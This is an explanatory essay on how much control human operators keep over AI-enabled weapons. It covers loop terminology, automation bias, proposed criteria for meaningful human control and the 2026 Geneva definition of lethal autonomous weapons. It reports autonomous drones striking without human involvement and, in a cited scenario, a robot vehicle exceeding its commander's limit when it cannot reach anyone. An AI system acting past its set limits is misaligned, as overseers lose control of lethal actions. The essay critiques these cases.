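# Human control of AI-enabled weapons when the human works through crowds, swarm interfaces or brain–computer links

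## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must give the command before each attack. Engineers use "loop" to mean the cycle in which a system senses, chooses a response and acts, and the term is older than weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Military officials later used the phrase as a reassurance. In 2021 a US colonel who worked on defences against small drones told reporters that the armed forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision.

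The phrase "human in the loop" indicates that a person is present, but not what that person can see, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse. To judge whether that person protects anyone, it helps to know what happens in an attack before and after the command.

### The steps of an attack

"Targeting" is the military term for choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The US doctrine for it is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). DiNapoli, working from an earlier edition, counts six stages in the cycle for planned targets, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. For unexpected targets, staffs use a faster sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg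 and reported in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

An attack can be described in plain language as seven steps. Suppose a force is hunting a truck that launches rockets from a farming valley.

1. Collecting data. Drones film the valley and radio units record calls. A commander decides where to point the cameras, and so what anyone will later be able to check.
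2. Detecting. Someone finds a truck in the footage. An analyst can watch the whole video, or can look only at the frames that an image-recognition model has marked, in which case the analyst never sees what the model missed.
3. Identifying. The truck is either the launcher or a farmer's flatbed with irrigation pipes on it. An analyst can compare the footage with the radio calls, or can accept the software's classification.
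4. Nominating. Staff officers put the truck on a list of proposed targets, with its position, the evidence and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. Software can draw up this list too.
5. Approving. A commander, often with a legal adviser in the room, accepts or refuses the nomination and settles on a weapon.
6. Firing. An operator releases the weapon. With some weapons the operator can still turn it away in flight.
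7. Assessing. Analysts look at what the weapon hit and who was there. If they skip this step or do it badly, the same mistake can go into the next attack.

A person or a program can carry out any of these steps. At Project Convergence, a US Army demonstration in 2020, three programs carried out most of them in sequence. TITAN, a ground station, combined data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired each target with a weapon. A commander who approved such a pairing would be in the loop, but everything they knew about the target would have come through software.

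### In, on and out of the loop

A human on the loop watches the system and can stop an attack that it would otherwise carry out. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. In the valley example, an operator in the loop has to press a button before the missile leaves the drone. An operator on the loop sees that the drone is about to fire and has, say, twenty seconds to press "stop". An operator out of the loop sends the drone into the valley, and it attacks whatever it classifies as a launcher.

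The practical difference between being in and on the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator in the loop is distracted, confused or asleep, the weapon doesn't fire and the force misses a target. An operator on the loop has to step in to stop an attack, so the same lapse can kill a civilian.

Attacks with nobody in or on the loop have already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024 and killed at least two combatants, probably the first deaths of this kind. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. Somebody had still selected that area, and if selecting an area counts as being in the loop, hardly any weapon is out of it. The lawyer James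 Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine, but on that reading the phrase no longer excludes any weapon.

Fast weapons can make it unclear whether a human is in the loop. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has only a moment before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, and some critics say that a person with so little time is really out of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Pentagon should drop the loop vocabulary and ask for meaningful human control, which means enough human influence over an attack to comply with the law and keep someone responsible (there are competing criteria for how much is enough). DiNapoli's criticism of the vocabulary seems right, but "in", "on" and "out of"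 the loop are still useful for describing a person's position, as long as nobody treats the position as evidence of how much control the person has.

The legal categories also depend on the operator's role. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The rest of the definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous in US terms. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that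 it is unclear how large or loose a "group" can be. This matters because selecting "any launcher in that valley" is very different from selecting "that truck".

The directive's wording may change, since the US president ordered on June 5, 2026, that it be updated within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition of a *lethal autonomous weapon system*, roughly a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human carrying out those tasks. Delegates at UN talks in Geneva worked on a definition that year.

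CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes decision-support systems as software that uses AI tools to ingest, generate, share and act upon information. These systems do not carry out the attack itself. Puscas (2022) explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon system is not autonomous in itself if a program finds a truck and shows it to a person who can decide whether to engage. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls that chain.

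That line is easy to draw on paper. In practice it depends on whether the person at the approving step ever says no.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing it against other evidence. Operators show this bias when they follow the machine even though they have contrary evidence or could easily get it, not when they simply rely on a good instrument.

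An officer's overall record can hide a failure to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the software in the valley is wrong in one nomination out of fifty. An officer who approves every nomination will make the right call 98 percent of the time but will stop none of the wrongful attacks.

According to Puscas, the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the tallest trees fall the farthest. Part of the cause is inattention, since people cannot keep watch for hours over a process in which nothing happens. One expert whom Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens until something suddenly does, and where even a good display does not make the situation easy to grasp.

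Puscas's standard example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had a cluttered, badly designed display, and its operators wrongly believed the airliner was a fighter descending towards them. She also blames overconfidence in Aegis, which left the crew unwilling to challenge the identification. The two failures need different remedies, because a better display helps a crew read the evidence correctly but does little to make them question the system.

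Speed leaves less time for any questioning. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The law that the human has to apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three duties that bear on every attack.

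*Distinction* means attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. If the truck in the valley is the farmer's flatbed, nobody may attack it, however much the force wants to destroy the real launcher.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Suppose the truck is the launcher and stands beside an apartment block with forty people at home. The commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula converts one into the other. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town brings a greater military advantage than destroying one with no rockets left, so somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage at the time.

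*Precautions* are the feasible steps that verify the target and reduce the harm. The commander might wait an hour for the truck to drive away from the block, choose a smaller warhead, or send a second drone for a closer look. The duty continues after the commander approves the attack. If a school bus then pulls up beside the truck, the attackers must call the attack off if they still can, so somebody has to keep watching.

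These duties apply to each attack separately, while an Article 36 review covers the weapon in general, before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

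Decision-support software often falls outside both this check and the Pentagon's directive. Michael Meier, a US Army legal adviser whom DiNapoli cites, observed that none of the three programs at Project Convergence is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover them and they would probably never undergo formal weapons reviews. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that legal scholars have focused on autonomous weapons and paid comparatively little attention to decision support. Most of the legal burden for such software therefore falls on the person who approves the attack.

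### What the human is there to do

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a human in a loop can play, including slowing a process down and preserving a job for a person. DiNapoli uses the list to argue that "human in the loop" can mean almost anything. For weapons, the argument is mostly about four purposes: catching errors, applying the law, bearing responsibility and respecting the dignity of the people under attack.

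In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement using a case in which it failed. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and they were twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

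Ramos still wants a person to decide, arguing that soldiers read intent and context while a computer only matches patterns. A child crouched by a roadside, for example, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, regard such gaps as temporary. Ramos's own story does not settle the question, because well-placed human observers agreed with one another and were wrong, and Ramos grants that software flagging contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome. If machines become better than soldiers at judging whether such a child is a threat, the argument for keeping a human to catch errors weakens, at least for the cases machines handle well.

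Applying the law requires both estimation and judgement. A program might estimate how many people are in an apartment block more accurately than any officer, but deciding whether their likely deaths are excessive requires judgement, and the law places that duty on people. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued in 2018 that humans must therefore keep making the decisions to kill, injure and destroy.

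Ramos's account is strongest on responsibility. The officer told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, and no program can take responsibility in that way. But a human can also be kept in the loop to take the blame. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Holding someone responsible is fair only if that person could have understood what was happening and changed it.

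According to the argument from dignity, killing people because a sensor reading matched a pattern wrongs them, even when the match is correct, and someone should at least have considered them as human beings. One objection is that artillery crews have rarely seen the people they shell. Defenders of the argument have to reply that someone involved in the attack thought about who was there. A two-second click on a list of coordinates hardly meets that standard.

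All four purposes assume that one attentive person sees the evidence and decides. Puscas describes this attention using the standard model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. In the valley, that person would see the truck and the apartment block, realise that the residents are at home, and foresee that the truck will soon drive off.

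Crowd labelling spreads the judgement about targets across many workers, who label images to train a model long before any attack and without seeing the eventual target. A swarm interface puts one operator in charge of dozens or hundreds of drones, so the operator cannot examine the evidence behind each attack. A brain–computer link can register a response in the operator's brain before the operator has thought the matter over, and some devices also stimulate the brain that is making the judgement. An official could truthfully report that each of these arrangements has a human in the loop, but that human might not stop a mistaken attack, such as one on a farmer's truck.

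## Criteria proposed for meaningful human control

The British non-profit organisation Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). Many governments took it up, partly because it left "meaningful" undefined. Lawyers, psychologists, engineers and philosophers have since proposed criteria. Their criteria overlap a good deal, but they disagree about some basic points, such as whether a person with only seconds to decide can be in control at all.

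One case shows the disagreements. Software on a drone over a farming valley has just classified a truck as a rocket launcher. The truck is actually a farmer's flatbed carrying irrigation pipes. An operator sees it on a screen with a box drawn around it. The drone will fire in four seconds unless the operator presses a stop button, which always works.

### What the operator has to know

Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. The organisation derives four elements from this:

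- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, the weapon and the place of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of stepping in later
- accountability, both for the commander and for those who build the system and supply the information

The stop button provides only the possibility of intervening. Whether the other criteria are met depends on what happened before the four seconds began. If a commander studied this particular truck an hour ago and judged it a lawful target, the button is a final check on that judgement. If the commander only sent the drone to look for launchers, the operator is the only person to judge an attack on this truck, and has only a box on a screen to go by.

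This difference matters to Article 36 because the law of armed conflict requires a legal judgement about each "attack". An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some limit in space and time. If weapons search for longer over wider areas, a force could start to treat a whole day's hunting for targets in the valley as one attack and assess it only once. The day might look acceptable as a whole but include strikes that nobody would have approved individually. Article 36 adds that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer search always reduce control, because people come and go and the commander's information goes out of date.

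The organisation's 2013 version was stricter about stop buttons. It required a human to start each attack by a positive action, so an attack that goes ahead unless the operator stops it fails the requirement, however long the operator has to respond. The attack could pass only if launching the drone counted as the positive action, which again stretches "an attack" to cover everything the drone does afterwards.

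Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons and identified three common components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over it. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This is not meaningful control because the person has no say in anything important about the attack.

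Their list includes neither a stop button nor a minimum decision time. They point out that a stone can't be called back once it leaves a sling, and that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They still consider the pilot in control because the pilot combines the sensor picture with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation. By this standard, an operator who has watched a valley all week and knows a local farmer's truck might exercise control in four seconds, while one who sat down a minute ago could not, even with the same screen and button.

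They argue for a flexible standard partly on the grounds that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they have long used without controversy. That is a good reason to expect a strict definition to fail in negotiations, but it doesn't show that a looser one protects civilians. The comparison with the pilot also overstates the control held by the operator in the valley, who is only on the loop and cannot stop the weapon from firing by hesitating.

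### How much thinking fits into four seconds

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), thinks that time matters a great deal. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) relies on the distinction in psychology between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast, and people use it to ride a bicycle. Deliberate reasoning is slow and takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

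People who reason automatically make four kinds of mistake that matter in choosing targets. They immediately settle on one reading of ambiguous evidence without looking for another. They invent causes and intentions, for example by mistaking a group loading muck rakes onto a truck for a group loading rifles. They show automation bias. They also build a story from the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile if they haven't seen the wolf chasing his goats. An image of pipes on a flatbed truck, with a box already drawn around them, makes all four mistakes more likely.

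Sharkey then sorts human control of weapons into five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

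Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, says level 2 could be acceptable if the human really does deliberate, and rejects the other three. The four-second button is at level 4. Sharkey objects to this level because the short time leaves no room for doubt and because an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. As an example of errors under a fast veto, Sharkey cites the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three aircrew.

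The rejection of level 3 goes further, because level 3, where a person must approve each attack, is what "human in the loop" means. Sharkey's evidence is an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who worked at level 3 were significantly less accurate. The experiment shows that approval can fail in the cases where it is needed, but not that it always must. An operator at level 3 who has an hour to review the raw footage is in a very different position from one who has a queue of eighty targets and little time.

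Sharkey ends with five conditions. A commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to ICRAC's 2014 version of these conditions, arguing that nobody has had such full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They are right about the word "full", but their objection doesn't apply to the condition on deliberation, because an operator with incomplete information can still need time to think about it.

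A quick reaction can still be a thoughtful one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes someone overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. The paper counts this as a real decision. The danger to the worker is obvious, and stopping the robot is the natural response. But the drone operator in the valley sees nothing on the screen that looks like danger to a farmer. Four seconds may be enough to react to an obvious mistake, but this operator first has to discover that there is one.

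### Whether the operator would have stopped the attack

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven derive two conditions for control, called tracking and tracing, from a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people who act through machines.

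Tracking means that the whole system of human and machine responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and to the facts those reasons depend on. It depends on whether the machine's behaviour would change if the reasons did. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers, by contrast, usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine.

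The definition borrows from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose an operator uses a sensor, a program or a person to find out whether children are present at the target. This method must be one that would lead to the belief that children are present if they were, and would not lead to that belief if they were not. The system must then act differently depending on the result.

A good record does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The software in the valley could likewise have learned to recognise launchers by long tubes on the back of a truck.

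The tracking criterion can be applied to the stop button by changing only the truck and keeping the operator, the screen and the four seconds the same. If the drone fires at the flatbed just as it fires at the launcher, the attack does not track anyone's reasons for sparing farmers, and the working button has made no difference. Of all the criteria, tracking comes closest to testing whether the human protects anybody.

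Under the tracking condition, the relevant reasons can be those of designers, commanders or legislators, not only the operator's. A drone that reliably spared flatbeds could therefore satisfy the condition with no operator, which is awkward for those who defend the operator's role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for bad ends. Somebody must decide whose reasons are relevant, and people who agree on the definition may still disagree about that.

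The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person must have "a proper moral understanding" of what the system does. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of physicians and decision software, quotes this phrase from the original formulation. The standard example is a drunk driver, who could not drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink.

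If the operator in the valley could not have recognised the flatbed in time, responsibility traces back to whoever chose four seconds. The operator may still bear some of it, because users of such systems have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Tracing alone would not have helped the farmer, because blame can be traced to the right person even when nobody was in a position to prevent the attack.

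### Limits set before the launch

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier proposals into five connected elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Awareness covers both the weapon and the situation on the ground. It informs weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control, which means limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Awareness and context control make prediction possible. If the first four elements are in place, it is reasonable to hold someone accountable. Awareness can fail because people don't understand the system, trust it too much, or know too little about its surroundings.

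In the valley, a commander could confine the drone to one stretch of road closed to farm traffic, let it search for only twenty minutes, and give it a small warhead. Those limits would protect the farmer more than giving the operator a fifth or sixth second to press the button. The operator would also know roughly what will happen if nobody presses it, whereas no one can predict what a drone will find if it may search the whole valley all day.

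In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon and every use. They give the human three roles: a fail-safe against malfunctions, someone who can be held legally responsible, and a moral agent who decides about the lives of the people under attack, including soldiers.

They adopt Sharkey's levels with small changes. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions through if–then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states the level of control. Approval at level 3 might be enough for a target that commanders chose during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. A veto at level 4 might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Loitering, learned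 decision-making and swarming make weapons harder to predict, so they require level 1 or 2. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a longer version, rules out level 5.

So the same button could be acceptable on a rocket-defence battery and unacceptable on the drone. A delay in shooting down rockets can kill the people the battery defends, whereas a second look before the drone shoots at an occupied vehicle will often mean, at worst, losing the target. Even for the battery, Amoroso and Tamburrini do not quite endorse a four-second veto. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human a "restricted time to veto", while their version requires only that the human keep the power to override the program and abort the attack.

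The operator in the valley can act as the fail-safe, one of the three roles, if the fault is obvious, for example if the box is around a school bus. But four seconds is too little time to act as a moral agent.

### The condition of the person at the button

Sterz and colleagues write about the oversight of high-risk AI in general, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

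- *Causal power*: the person can really change what the system does or what comes of it. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the likely effect of stepping in.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

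A person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions. The working button gives the operator causal power, but with four seconds and a box on a screen, the operator probably lacks adequate knowledge. Sterz and colleagues warn that a few seconds may be too short to gain that knowledge, and that an operator with only a split second to override can lose even the power to act.

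Weapons lawyers say little about self-control. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take it away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fischer and Ravizza excuse people for a similar reason when potent drugs or direct manipulation of the brain have bypassed how they make decisions. On this account, an operator eleven hours into a quiet shift has less control over the weapon than a rested colleague with the same button.

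An operator's intentions depend partly on the employer, who may give one person the conflicting duties of finding targets and guarding against wrongful attacks. Sterz and colleagues also point out that accountability, which every proposal is meant to increase, can backfire. Operators who must file a report each time they overrule the system, and who doubt they could justify doing so, may let a questionable attack go ahead.

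The machine's suggestion also influences the person's judgment. A judge who has seen a program's high risk score for a defendant tends to notice evidence that fits the score. One remedy is to have people form their own judgment before they see the program's recommendation. This does not work with a veto, because the operator sees the program's answer first.

Under the criteria above, the human's role is to catch mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that human control would matter even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier may spare an enemy whom it would be legal to kill. An autonomous weapon, they argue, systematically applies force to the full extent the law allows. A commander could program some restraint in advance, but only for situations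 someone had foreseen. If their argument is right, an operator needs to be free to stop a lawful attack as well as a mistaken one, and an operator whose superiors would punish them for sparing a real launcher crew doesn't have that freedom.

### Control, judgement or command

The United States avoids the word "control", and Directive 3000.09 instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that US officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator who only pressed a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations could control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little judgment.

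Article 36 uses nearly the same example, an operator who presses a button but lets the machine decide, to show what does not count as control. Such an operator fails both standards, so up to this point the two sides disagree mostly about wording. In a 2018 statement to the UN talks, ICRAC objected that the American phrase "appropriate human judgement" is as blunt a term as "in the loop".

The main difference is the delegation's next point, that judgment can be implemented through automation. If engineers and commanders can build their judgment into the drone, nobody may need to watch it. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, which rests on trust in the system's performance. They contrast it with direct control, in which the machine depends on a human who can, for example, override it. They also find some direct control in the directive, under which a weapon should break off an attack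 or seek further input if it cannot complete the attack as its operator intended. That safeguard works when the machine is in difficulty, but it does not protect the farmer if the software is confident that the flatbed is a launcher, because the software will not detect a problem.

Another criticism is that the lone operator is the wrong person to examine. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof holds that control is spread across a military organisation. Horowitz and Scharre's description of air strikes supports this. On a planned strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen and authorised the target, and the pilot only carries out the mission. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* adds software developers, who choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide where, for how long and against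 what the weapon may operate. Operators guide, watch and stop it, and may have the least control of the three groups.

This is a convincing account of where mistakes begin, but when many people share control, each of them can assume that somebody else has checked. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from many people and machines, but insists that it must come together at a point where someone can make an informed judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning. That can work for a fixed target such as a bridge, but it works badly for a truck that the drone comes across two hours after launch.

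In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) see a conflict between control and autonomy and would drop the word "control". They propose the model of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to proceed. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared such limits to patients' advance directives about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues argue that an enemy can jam the link that constant supervision depends on, and that waiting for a human loses the speed that makes the machine useful.

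Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story. A robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital under fire. The commander picks a partly hidden route and instructs the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's action as the initiative one would expect of a good human subordinate.

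The same sequence would be alarming with an armed drone. The machine goes past a limit because it cannot reach anyone, and permission comes after the act has begun. An ambulance that loses contact should carry on by default, but a weapon can hold its fire. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't extend to machines, and that a commander can only have confidence in how a machine behaves. They also argue that there is never a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment. That chain exists, but tracing requires a person who understood, and the chain may not include anyone who could have foreseen the attack on the flatbed. Their proposal is still useful where supervision is bound to fail, because a commander who sets narrow limits helps the farmer more than an operator who only appears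 to be watching.

### Six questions

There is more agreement about the substance than about the words. Hepworth and colleagues credit Ekelhof and the researcher Amanda Eklund with identifying four features that most definitions share: trained and informed operators, the means and the time to intervene, a predictable and reliable system, and a framework of accountability. The work on automatic reasoning and on oversight adds independence from the machine. Put as questions about a particular person and a particular attack, this comes to six:

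1. Does the person know enough? They need facts about the target, the people nearby and the weapon's weaknesses, and if all of those facts come from the software under supervision, they cannot check it.
2. Do they have time? There must be time to look at the evidence and doubt it, as well as time to press the button.
3. Do they have the power to stop the attack? The button and the link must work, and superiors must accept a refusal.
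4. Do they judge independently of the machine? The test is whether they would have decided differently if the machine had been wrong. Someone too exhausted or drugged to weigh the evidence also fails it.
5. Can they foresee the effect? They should know roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when, including after it is out of reach.
6. Do they answer for it? Somebody must, but it is fair to blame this person only so far as the answers to the other five questions are yes.

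## The text agreed in Geneva in 2026 and the human whose part is nominal

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that they left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and kept revising it. On the evening of Friday 4 September 2026 he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting finish its work after the deadline, and the group adopted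 its final report that night.

The July 2024 draft covered weapons whose human operator contributes almost nothing. The sentence covering them was gone by December 2025, so it is unclear whether the definition includes a weapon when a person approves every attack without thinking.

### How the definition changed

Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces the early draft. The draft's definition, which is close to the American one, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The next sentence added weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". The draft did not define "nominal", but it can reasonably be read as approval by a person who lacks the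 time, knowledge or freedom to refuse. Article 36 supported the added sentence as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations.

The sentence mattered even more because a later provision of the same draft prohibited LAWS "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement". Together, the two provisions would have brought a weapon with a nominal approver into the definition and then banned it.

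By November 2024 the definition referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that works without intervention by a "human user" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, changed "user" to "operator" and covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks". It contained no sentence about nominal input, but a sub-paragraph specified that a weapon stays within the definition if the operator only sets the parameters of its targets.

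In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the law professor Aurel Sari quotes the final definition, which is paragraph 25 of the report. It covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three sub-paragraphs follow, on targets people have set in advance, the weapon's effects, and possible changes to the definition. None is about nominal human input.

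Sari thinks "operating together" is looser than the earlier phrase "functionally integrated". Under the earlier wording, a weather station that supplied data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a truck, a program on a distant server may classify it, and the nearest drone may attack it. The combination can be different for the next truck. The final wording might therefore cover some decision-support software that weapons reviews usually leave out, although Sari doubts that anyone has settled whether states intended this.

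### What the report keeps on human control

The December 2025 draft is the clearest guide to what states were bargaining over. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law, and it listed measures by which states should ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human"
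- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, with use only against military objects

Other parts of the draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces", training, and measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The opening words of the corresponding list of limits had changed from "States must" in July 2024 to "States should" by December 2025.

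The limits on area and time would again matter more to the farmer in the valley than timely deactivation, which only guarantees that the stop button works. The draft set no minimum time for a decision and did not protect an operator who refuses.

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report keeps a requirement of control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also includes measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", and provisions on responsibility. He called this "a monumental result".

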